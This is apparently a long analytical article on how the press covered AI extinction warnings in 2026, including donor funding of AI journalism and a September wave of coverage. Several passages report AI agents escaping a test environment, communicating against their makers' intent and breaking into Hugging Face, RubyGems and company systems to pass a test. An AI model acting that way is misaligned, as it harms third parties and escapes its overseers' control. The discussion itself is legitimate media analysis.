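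Limited space is an honest reason for an editor to turn down an article on AI danger. She can use Price's threshold to decide whether a subject deserves attention, but not how much space to give it. If she chose articles by multiplying probability by loss, extinction would always come first, and she would lose subscribers by running the same article every day. The tenth article on a danger adds less than the first, so even an editor who agrees with Price could say that she has covered the subject enough. *Nature*'s editors gave a different reason, and they also told everyone else to stop talking about the subject.

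*Nature*'s charge that talk of doom serves the companies can be true even if the speakers are sincere, because a machine that could end the world sounds valuable. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) calls such warnings self-flattery and notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the power grid while trying to sell them his company's products. His interest in the sale is a good reason to distrust him on the power grid, but it gives little reason to dismiss a professor such as Russell.

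### The distraction claim in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Within days Altman, Musk and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that companies invite suspicion of hypocrisy or marketing when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up AI, but also that they see new models weeks before the public does.

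Opinion editors easily found writers who suspected that warnings of AI doom were a sales pitch. The socialist magazine Jacobin published *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), illustrated with a still from *Terminator 2*. The business magazine Fortune followed in October with Serazio (2026), *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, so the idea also appeared outside the left.

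Lennard (2026) restated the distraction claim in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September. Unlike *Nature*'s editors, she set motives aside, writing that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against the idea that the warnings are good advertising.

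Her evidence of public opposition also counts against the distraction claim. By then famous people had been warning the public of extinction for more than a decade, and people still organised against data centres. Axios reported that until that week much of the backlash against AI had been about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Opposition might have grown even faster without the warnings, but Lennard shows only that a distraction would have been convenient, not that it worked.

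The science writer Philip Ball made the argument the same day in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published in the British magazine The New World. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, on how claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for fraud, deepfakes and other present dangers, intentionally or not.

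Ball also had to address an incident that *Nature*'s editors had not. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment the company had meant to seal and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Coxon pointed to this when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the system a route to the internet. The operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. In Ball's view, reports that the AI had "gone rogue" wrongly blamed the machine instead of OpenAI.

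Mitchell's account may well be right, but it is as consistent with the argument for AI danger as with Ball's. Carlsmith expects makers to misjudge their systems, and an off switch is little use when nobody is watching. But breaking into one company's computers falls far short of taking power that humanity could never recover, so Ball had good reason to want more from Coxon.

*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, published by the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, called the AI agents' breach of Hugging Face "extremely bad", but argued that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. That argument overlooks the fact that the agents got in whether or not they had minds. Michael Chorost made much the same mistake in *Slate* in 2016.

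The breach hardly changed these writers' conclusion. They treated it as corporate negligence, which is an immediate harm, but it was also a small-scale case of people losing control of an AI system. The distraction claim is hard to apply to an event like this, because a reporter who investigates it covers both the immediate harm and the loss of control.

Ball's complaint about journalists is stronger than his case against the warnings. In a longer article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that the real counter-argument is about framing rather than "numbers or probabilities". That can't answer Price, whose argument is about probabilities. But Ball also complains that hardly anyone asked where Hubinger's 10% came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked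 him how he would arrive at such a number. His answer would have been useful both to Price, who wants the public to listen to experts, and to Ball, who thinks these experts have little to go on.

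## Who pays for reporting on AI

Critics who call warnings of extinction a sales pitch suspect that money shapes what the public hears about AI. Donors who worry about AI and companies that sell it both give money directly to newsrooms, which accept it because they have less of their own. The Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) reports that more than two American newspapers closed in 2026 for every news outlet that opened. Press Forward, the nonprofit in the headline, supports local news on every subject, so it is ordinary for donors to pay for reporting on AI.

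### How the money enters a newsroom

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays reporters to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, a fellow takes a three-month course and then works in a newsroom for nine months, with a possible one-year extension. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. Host newsrooms choose from applicants Tarbell has already screened with a work test and an interview.

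Outside money also reaches newsrooms in other forms:

| Money | Who chooses the reporter | Who assigns and edits stories | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | The funder screens applicants, then newsrooms interview them | The newsroom | The funder names its fellows, but the newsroom decides whether to add a note to a story |
| Story grant | The funder picks from the journalists who apply | The outlet that publishes the story | The funder lists stories it supported, but the outlet decides whether to add a note |
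| Company money for tools | The newsroom, which hires a technologist instead of a reporter | The newsroom | The company announces the grant |
| Archive licence | The newsroom | The newsroom | The company or publisher announces the deal |

Tarbell's story grants range from $1,000 to $15,000. Its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists stories the center has supported through its programmes, including one in TIME on engineered pandemics, one in *MIT Technology Review* on AI's energy use and one in WIRED on AI gambling agents.

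Editorial independence normally means that a donor cannot see or change a story before publication. AJI, an American journalism institute, follows a standard that lets it take donations for a particular topic but gives the donor no right of review. This prevents donors from changing individual stories, but a donor who pays for an AI reporter instead of a housing reporter still changes what the newspaper covers.

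Donors also disagree about which AI stories matter. Tarbell's fundraising page mentions deepfake nudes and biased algorithms, but also the fear that uncontrollable AI could cause human extinction. The Pulitzer Center, which gives each of its AI fellows up to $25,000, prefers stories about immediate harms. In its announcement of the 2026–27 fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Even if both organisations leave their reporters entirely free, they may get different stories because they choose different reporters.

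### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. In December the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), the company objected to who had paid for the reporting rather than to the reporting itself. The NBC article was written by a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell received some of its money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2015 open letter and was one of the groups mentioned in the article. NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

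By then, TIME had taken four Tarbell fellows over several years, The Verge had taken several, and Bloomberg, the *Los Angeles Times* and The Information had also hosted them. Semafor itself had hosted one but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows answered to the newsrooms' editors.

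Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

Crosson is right that who pays a reporter doesn't change whether a story is true, in this case whether OpenAI threatened the nonprofits. But OpenAI's complaint about disclosure was also fair, because a group in the article had given money to the organisation that paid the author. NBC should have told readers this at the start.

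But the note pointed them to a rather small donor. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a compilation of public grant records, lists about $26 million in gifts to Tarbell between 2022 and the autumn of 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $150,000 of this, or about 0.6%. According to FLI's *Tarbell* (2025), that money was for story grants, not the fellowship, although a gift for one programme can free up money for another.

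Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplied 89%. It was set up to manage the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Tani says it has ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. So a fellow who writes about either company has a possible conflict of interest, and Coefficient gave far more money than FLI did. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's director of communications and a former executive editor of TIME, told Semafor that the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions.

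Pooling money from several donors can limit each one's influence. A Chicago fund collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors and divided it among 12 news organisations for immigration reporting, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tarbell has 11 funders by Manifund's count, but almost 90% of its money comes from one of them, so having the others does little to limit that funder's influence.

Tani credited Tarbell's fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops", including some critical of Anthropic. But he thought editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, because trust in the media was so low. A similar concern once led WNET, a public television station, to return a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after the series it supported began, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The station said it wanted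 to eliminate "any perception" that the foundation's interests had influenced the reporting.

Tarbell has kept growing, and in October 2026 it promised newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". The first grants were $250,000 for a reporting team at the American public broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists priorities including AI companies, lobbying, China and jobs, as well as AI's "transformative potential". Recipients keep editorial control.

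### The charge against TIME

During the wave of warnings in September 2026, TIME published the cover story "The AI Tipping Point" by Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo. On 15 September, Jordan Schachtel wrote on X that two of the three "are funded by the Tarbell Center" and that TIME had not disclosed this. The conservative website Townhall repeated the charge and named Booth and Perrigo, but called them only "affiliated" with Tarbell and said that TIME had "reportedly" left this out. Townhall cited no evidence apart from Schachtel's post and quoted no reply from TIME or Tarbell.

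Tarbell may have supported the two reporters at some point without still paying them in September 2026. In a staff memo published two weeks before Schachtel's post, TIME (2026) called Perrigo a correspondent and announced that Booth, who had joined in 2024, was becoming a staff writer. The memo does not mention Tarbell. Job titles alone are weak evidence, since fellows also work as reporters. But if Booth came to TIME as a fellow, and his placement began in September 2024 and ran for the full nine months and the extra year, it would have ended by the middle of 2026. Townhall doesn't explain what Perrigo's affiliation was.

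The claim that Tarbell was funding both men at the time is unproven, and for Booth it is probably wrong. TIME may still have failed to mention a past connection. Mother Jones asks its journalists, in its *Editorial Standards and Practices*, to disclose "any reasonably perceived conflict" in the story itself. People can disagree about whether a fellowship that has ended counts, but if either reporter had one, TIME could easily have added a sentence saying so. It has publicised such support before, when it announced that the Outrider Foundation was giving one of its correspondents a fellowship to report on nuclear security (TIME, 2023).

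Schachtel's other claims go further than the evidence. He called Tarbell "controlled by" Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving must have a good deal of leverage because it provides most of Tarbell's money, but that doesn't mean it makes the decisions. He also wrote that Tarbell pays journalists large grants to insert alarming stories into prominent outlets, but Townhall offers no evidence for this. Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily makes the concerns about AI unfounded.

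TIME also has financial reasons to please the AI industry, which Townhall doesn't mention. The same memo praises a cover story based on "unprecedented access" inside OpenAI and announces a new conference for AI leaders in Washington. A magazine that needs company heads for interviews and events could lose their cooperation if it frightens readers about their products.

### Money from AI companies

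AI companies supply many of the people reporters quote, and they also give newsrooms money. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft launched a programme worth up to $10 million with the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism and owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. Each company gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for software and computing (OpenAI, 2024). Lenfest led the selection of projects, and the *Inquirer* was among the first five recipients. Each received $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*.

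These specialists build tools. The *Inquirer* planned a chatbot to search its archive, and the *Seattle Times* wanted AI to help sell advertising. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported that OpenAI would not get direct access to the newspapers' archives in return.

OpenAI also gave $5 million in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. The project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) announced another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits. Two months later, OpenAI promised Lenfest $5 million more in cash and up to $5 million in credits, according to Blake's *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (2026) on the trade site Auton AI News.

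OpenAI's commitments total about $28 million, slightly more than Tarbell has received from all its donors. About $10.5 million of that is credit for OpenAI products, which presumably costs the company less than its face value and may turn newsrooms into customers.

Tarbell pays people to write about AI, so any influence should be visible in their stories. Influence from OpenAI's grants, which pay mostly for software, would be harder to see. An editor whose sales department relies on OpenAI's credits might hesitate to assign an investigation of the company, and readers would never know. The accounts of these programmes show no sign that this has happened. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports. Some newsrooms have ties to both sides. The *Seattle Times*, for example, is a Lenfest recipient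 and a Tarbell partner.

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. OpenAI's 2024 deal with the publisher Hearst covered more than 40 local newspapers. Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, told the Columbia Journalism Review about his own company's deal with OpenAI, "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price ..." This income supports the whole company rather than one reporter, so every story it publishes about OpenAI carries the same potential conflict of interest, and readers depend on the publisher to disclose it.

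Advertising is at least hard to hide. In October 2026 Semafor, which had exposed Tarbell's funding, announced a show about AI sponsored exclusively by Google's Workspace with Gemini, according to TheWrap's *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast*.

### How to test whether funding changes coverage

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But its examples include self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy used by data centres, which reporters without outside funding also cover. The *Examiner* did not compare the fellows' articles with those reporters' work, and its reviewers knew who had paid for the articles.

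A fair test would compare AI stories by funded reporters with those by their colleagues at the same outlet in the same months. Researchers would remove the reporters' names, and coders who didn't know which stories were funded would record whether each one mentioned extinction, whom it quoted and whether it included a reply from the company concerned. If 20% of funded stories and 10% of the others mentioned extinction, researchers would need about 200 stories from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would actually need more, because stories by the same reporter tend to resemble each other.

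Even a clear difference between fellows' coverage and other reporters' might not be caused by the funding. Editors may give fellows the safety stories, or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply. Researchers could partly address this by comparing each fellow's work before and during the placement. They could also measure the effect on everything an outlet published by comparing newsrooms that received a fellow with newsrooms that wanted one but didn't get one.

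That effect could be small even if the reporters differ a lot. In the example above, if funded reporters wrote a tenth of an outlet's AI stories, the share mentioning extinction would rise only from 10% to 11%. But a fellow who writes just like everyone else might double the number of AI stories at a small newspaper, and so make the subject seem more important to its readers.

Semafor, the *Examiner* and Townhall cite no comparison of this kind in their articles on Tarbell, and Crosson cites none in his replies. His strongest outside support comes from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed. In comments collected by Manifund, Hobbhahn wrote that the fellows had read the papers they asked about and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. He was hardly neutral, since he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell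 at the time. Researchers could check his claim by asking specialists who had not been interviewed to mark the errors in each story, again without telling them who wrote it.

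## Why many outlets run the same warning at once

In September 2026, CNN, Fox News and an Argentine sports website all carried the same warning about AI as part of a wave of coverage, a short period in which many outlets report the same issue far more than usual. Outside money can't explain why all three carried it, because that money reaches only some newsrooms. Communication researchers call a large wave a media storm, and recognise it by how suddenly it starts, how much of the news it takes up and how long it lasts.

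### How a wave forms

A wave of coverage usually starts with an event that gives editors a timely reason to run the story and a line worth quoting. A few leading outlets report it, and other editors follow. Most of them can't judge the subject, so they take a rival's decision to run the story as a sign that it matters. Joining in is also safer, because an editor who misses a story that everyone else has will need to explain why, but nobody will blame her much for running a weak story that all her rivals ran too.

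Social media speeds this up. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, describes a "swarming effect" among journalists, who feel that the whole world is discussing something because the people they follow online are. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, adds that even a day's delay can hurt a story. That leaves editors little time to judge whether the story deserves the attention.

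An invented example shows how much the spread of a warning depends on how readily editors follow their rivals. Ten editors are considering the same warning, and each will run it once enough rivals have. The first editor needs no rivals, two editors need two, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first editor publishes, and nobody follows, because one rival isn't enough for anyone else. Now suppose the warning is the same, but a recent event has made editors more receptive, so that the other nine each need one rival fewer. The first story brings in two more, those three stories are enough for the next two editors, and soon all ten have run it.

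Outlets can also run the same story at once without imitating each other, if their editors all notice the same event and judge it the same way. Others publish the same text, so a reader who sees a warning in several places may be reading one reporter's work each time. In September 2026 an Associated Press report about the warning appeared on *Fortune*'s website, and a *Wall Street Journal* report appeared in the *Hindustan Times*. A Fox News column appeared on the site of a Maryland radio station and, in Spanish, on the sports site Formosa Deportiva.

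During a wave of coverage, editors accept related stories they would normally turn down. The *Journal* reported that week on a Bible study group in Miami and on the singer Sheryl Crow's opinion of AI leaders. Readers see more stories and may conclude that more is happening. One worshipper in Miami told his pastor that the danger felt "next level because it's everywhere in the press now".

Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at Oxford, described a slower pattern in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2023. In Straight Arrow's summary of his "hype cycle", a new technology first raises wild expectations, and the media then cast it as utopian or dystopian. After some months, more nuanced coverage appears and the hype dies down. Simon was describing coverage of new technology rather than of warnings, but his prediction that nuance comes late can be compared with the coverage in September 2026.

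### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on the first and largest stage of training AI models, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he added that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

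The *Wall Street Journal* carried Coxon's warning the same day, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN. On Wednesday morning, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026) described an "unusually broad wave of reaction" from pundits, politicians and investors. By Thursday, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) was reporting that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. On Friday, Howard Kurtz discussed the subject on his Fox News podcast about the media. *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) introduced the podcast by noting that politicians and pundits were now echoing the warnings.

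On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay on slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slowdown too. This may have kept the story from fading over the weekend. On Monday 14 September, NBC's breakfast programme *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" and President Trump called the push for caution a "hoax". ABC and NBC led their evening news with the subject that day. TIME had published its cover story on AI by Tuesday, in an issue dated 12 October.

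The networks' lead stories came six days after the resignation. That delay is consistent with imitation, but the networks also had a new event to report, a rare joint request by the heads of rival companies to slow down. The timeline alone can't show which mattered more.

### Why this warning and not an earlier one

Philip Ball pointed out in Prospect that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had given much the same warning years before. Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* observed on 10 September that the size of the reaction was new. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the message "never broke containment until now". Daniel Roher, whose documentary on the dangers of AI came out in March 2026, told the paper he had expected the film to have a bigger impact. Hindustan Times reprinted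 the *Journal*'s report as *America's great AI freakout has begun*.

The most likely difference is that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. These announcements correspond to the event in the invented example that makes every editor a little more receptive. The *Journal*'s reporters also describe worry about jobs and months of growing opposition to surveillance cameras and data centres, so many readers already distrusted the industry.

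Coxon was also a convenient source. He seemed to have inside knowledge, and he used vivid images, asking one television audience to imagine a million drones activating at once. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, which made him hard to dismiss as a salesman. He told Axios, though, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about what it would do under more pressure.

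Allies of the Trump administration suspected that nonprofits worried about AI had helped stage the resignation. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) reported that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a programme funded by Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports the Tarbell Center. Coxon told the *Journal* that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. The interviews on the first day suggest some preparation, but people who resign in protest often talk to a reporter first, and a scholarship four years earlier is poor evidence of a plot. It is also unlikely that a publicist arranged for Amodei, Altman and Trump to keep the story going.

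Nobody seems to have published a count of the stories or the hours of airtime, so the warning's share of the news is unknown. The available figures measure the audience. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Soares sold more books on the Wednesday than he usually did in a week. Coxon's thread passed 125 million views, but X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it.

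### How the ten per cent changed

Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for a period running to 2036. Some outlets merged the two statements when they repeated them. On ABC's *World News Tonight*, David Muir attributed Hubinger's figure of more than 10% to "a former AI researcher", although Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) credited the figure to a "whistleblower" and changed the deadline from 2036 to the next football World Cup, in 2030.

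Moving the date makes a large difference. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the summer of 2030 would be only about 4%. Hubinger probably had an even smaller figure in mind, because he had also written that current models were not an extinction threat. Coxon had likewise told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." Reports that quoted only each man's most frightening sentence left out these statements about current risk.

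*Fortune*'s headline on the Associated Press report said that Coxon had quit in alarm at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent most of those years at a different company. These mistakes could all have been accidental. A reporter who works from another outlet's summary has no reason to notice that the date and the percentage came from two different people.

The Irish Times also did better than most by setting the figure beside other forecasts. In one study, 89 experts and forecasters with good records put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the paper interviewed, thinks such estimates vary so widely because "we are clueless", which is a reason to distrust the 0.38% as well.

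### From extinction to encryption

The subject was still on television at the end of September. On 30 September, Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, complained that ABC and CBS had criticised a White House summit on AI for producing no regulation. The same week, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, and the journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, used the announcement as a news peg for another long explanation. By then the wave of coverage had lasted more than three weeks, though new events had kept restarting it.

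By late November at least some of the alarm was instead about AI as a threat to security. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* lists the stories its columnist had been reading. The *Guardian* reported that AI companies were sitting on a "bombshell" that could disrupt the security of banks and governments within months. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency", and then an American intelligence agency and several large technology companies urged organisations to prepare for AI that could break encryption. One column is weak evidence about two months of news. But these warnings concerned a particular failure that engineers could do something about, and Coxon's did not.

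Simon's cycle fits this only in part. The sorting into extremes happened within days, and Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that only two opinions were getting attention: that AI may well kill everyone, and that saying so is marketing. But doubts appeared almost as quickly, rather than several months later. On 10 September, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, criticized Coxon for not saying what people should do. The news site Zeteo soon published a pair of essays, one by Soares and one by the technology critic Paris Marx, who wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the warnings sounded like a science fiction film.

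Porto complains that reporters who cover AI rarely go back to see what happened. Coxon has given them a date to check, telling the *Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A newspaper could plan now to follow up then, although the word "could" will make it hard to say that he was wrong.

### Complaints about the coverage

Conservative critics saw the coverage as panic. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for NewsBusters, a conservative group's media-monitoring site, Bonilla (2026) called the warnings the "consensus top story" of 14 September and accused ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, a column for Fox News, complained that broadcasters offered "Forecasts, not facts". One of his examples, in the copy that Fox News supplied to the Maryland radio station, is an interview on *Today*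 in which a magazine journalist answered "Extremely worried" when Savannah Guthrie asked him how worried people should be.

Graham has a point about that exchange, because the question prompts people to express a mood rather than give a reason. His general rule is less convincing. The heads of competing companies had in fact asked for a slowdown, which was surprising. According to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, several Fox hosts instead compared the AI warnings to those about climate change and Covid, which they regarded as false alarms. The National Memo replies that the predicted warming has arrived. Even if it hadn't, a mistaken climate forecast would be weak evidence against warnings about AI.

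Fox was part of the wave too. Its anchor Bret Baier interviewed Coxon. Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, a newsletter hostile to the network, reviewed 20 hours of Fox programmes from the week ending 20 September and found hosts defending the AI industry. Outlets can copy each other's choice of subject and still frame it in opposite ways.

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) thought the press had been doing the industry a favour. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he wrote that the whole news cycle rested on executives' unsupported comments and the "vibes" of a man who had barely started his job. In his view, such stories let news companies chase clicks without confronting anyone powerful, and he would rather have read about the dismissal of government cybersecurity staff. In Prospect, Ball quotes a related objection from the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how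 expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which industry people get a respectful hearing and critics are either ignored or put in a "sceptics box".

Bode is right that reporters seldom asked for evidence, but he misreports the claim. He writes that the press told the public that software had become conscious, and that Coxon's main worry was "sentient" software. Coxon's thread is about systems that can hack, persuade and acquire resources, and it doesn't mention consciousness. Big Technology points out another problem with the idea that the warnings were advertising. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and talk of pauses threatened the growth investors were paying for. On the day he called for a slowdown, Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until 2027.

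Bode and Bonilla both suspect that the coverage makes it easier to pass laws that protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Bode wants reporters to investigate those companies, while Bonilla wants the networks to cover AI less alarmingly.

The columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". His complaint is the easiest of these to support, because it requires no theory about anybody's motives. A reader's question in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reposted exchange with two reporters, supports it. The reader had heard all the reports that AI could kill people but still didn't know how it would do so, and found the whole thing too vague to take seriously. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post*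 (2026) admits that the journalists covering the subject "have little idea how serious that threat is".

### Did the break-ins justify the volume?

Editors can answer all these critics by pointing to the break-ins. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and they also got into some of OpenAI's own systems. Singal reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The National Memo reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a software service called RubyGems. The Fox News columnist who mocked the "tidal wave" of coverage conceded, in the full text on Formosa Deportiva, that the Hugging Face attack made the problem more than theoretical.

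The reply is partly right, because the break-ins were real, had victims and needed to be reported. But they were weeks old when Coxon resigned. If they alone justified the volume of coverage, the largest wave should have come when the companies disclosed them. Nothing about them changed on 8 September except that a former employee had offered an opinion. The break-ins also can't support a figure such as 10%. One of the reporters in the reposted exchange went further and said that some of the industry's warnings rested on "a limited number of incidents with cherrypicked details". She added that the agents had only been following instructions to pass a test. That isn't reassuring, because breaking into another company's computers to pass a test is a fair example of a system reaching its goal by harmful means.

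The earlier waves had no such incidents behind them.

| | January 2015 | Spring 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An open letter asking for research on safe and beneficial AI | An open letter asking for a six-month pause, after the release of ChatGPT | The resignation of Jacob Coxon |
| Main sources | Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, often through old quotations | Musk, Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Yudkowsky | Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman, Hinton |
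| Evidence then available | Theoretical arguments and systems that did single tasks well | Chatbots that conversed fluently, and the opinions of leading researchers | The same opinions, plus AI agents that had broken into real companies |
| Arguments that got through | Machines may become powerful enough to end humanity | AI may cause extinction; such talk distracts from immediate harms | People who build AI fear it; their fear is a sales pitch |
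| Arguments left out | Why a machine would have the wrong goal; the letter's request for research | Why a system would try to gain power | How a break-in could lead to extinction; where the 10% came from; that current models cannot do it |

The table simplifies a great deal, and a diligent reader could have found every omitted argument somewhere. But it shows that the evidence improved much faster than the explanations. The sources also moved closer to the technology, from a physicist and a carmaker in 2015 to people who train the models. Ball thinks this made reporters less inquisitive, because they assumed that the models' makers knew best.

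Coxon gave part of the missing reasoning on CNN, where he described a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. That explains how a machine might become too capable to control, but not why it would do harm.

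## What measured coverage shows

Nobody has published a count of the AI stories of September 2026, but researchers have studied many earlier ones through content analysis, in which they collect news texts, code each one by fixed rules and count the codes. The results don't fit the usual complaints about the press well. Most studies of the years before ChatGPT found favorable coverage, and even after its release, extinction was a small part of newspaper coverage of AI.

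### Thirty years of one newspaper

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is the longest careful count of this coverage. It draws on everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million articles. Software picked out just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI on a five-point scale and ticked boxes for particular hopes and worries, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above the middle of the scale.

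Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. AI's share of the newspaper's coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, and the number of both optimistic and pessimistic articles grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and worry about jobs also grew. By 2010–2015, "doomsday" was one of the newspaper's keywords most closely associated with AI, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

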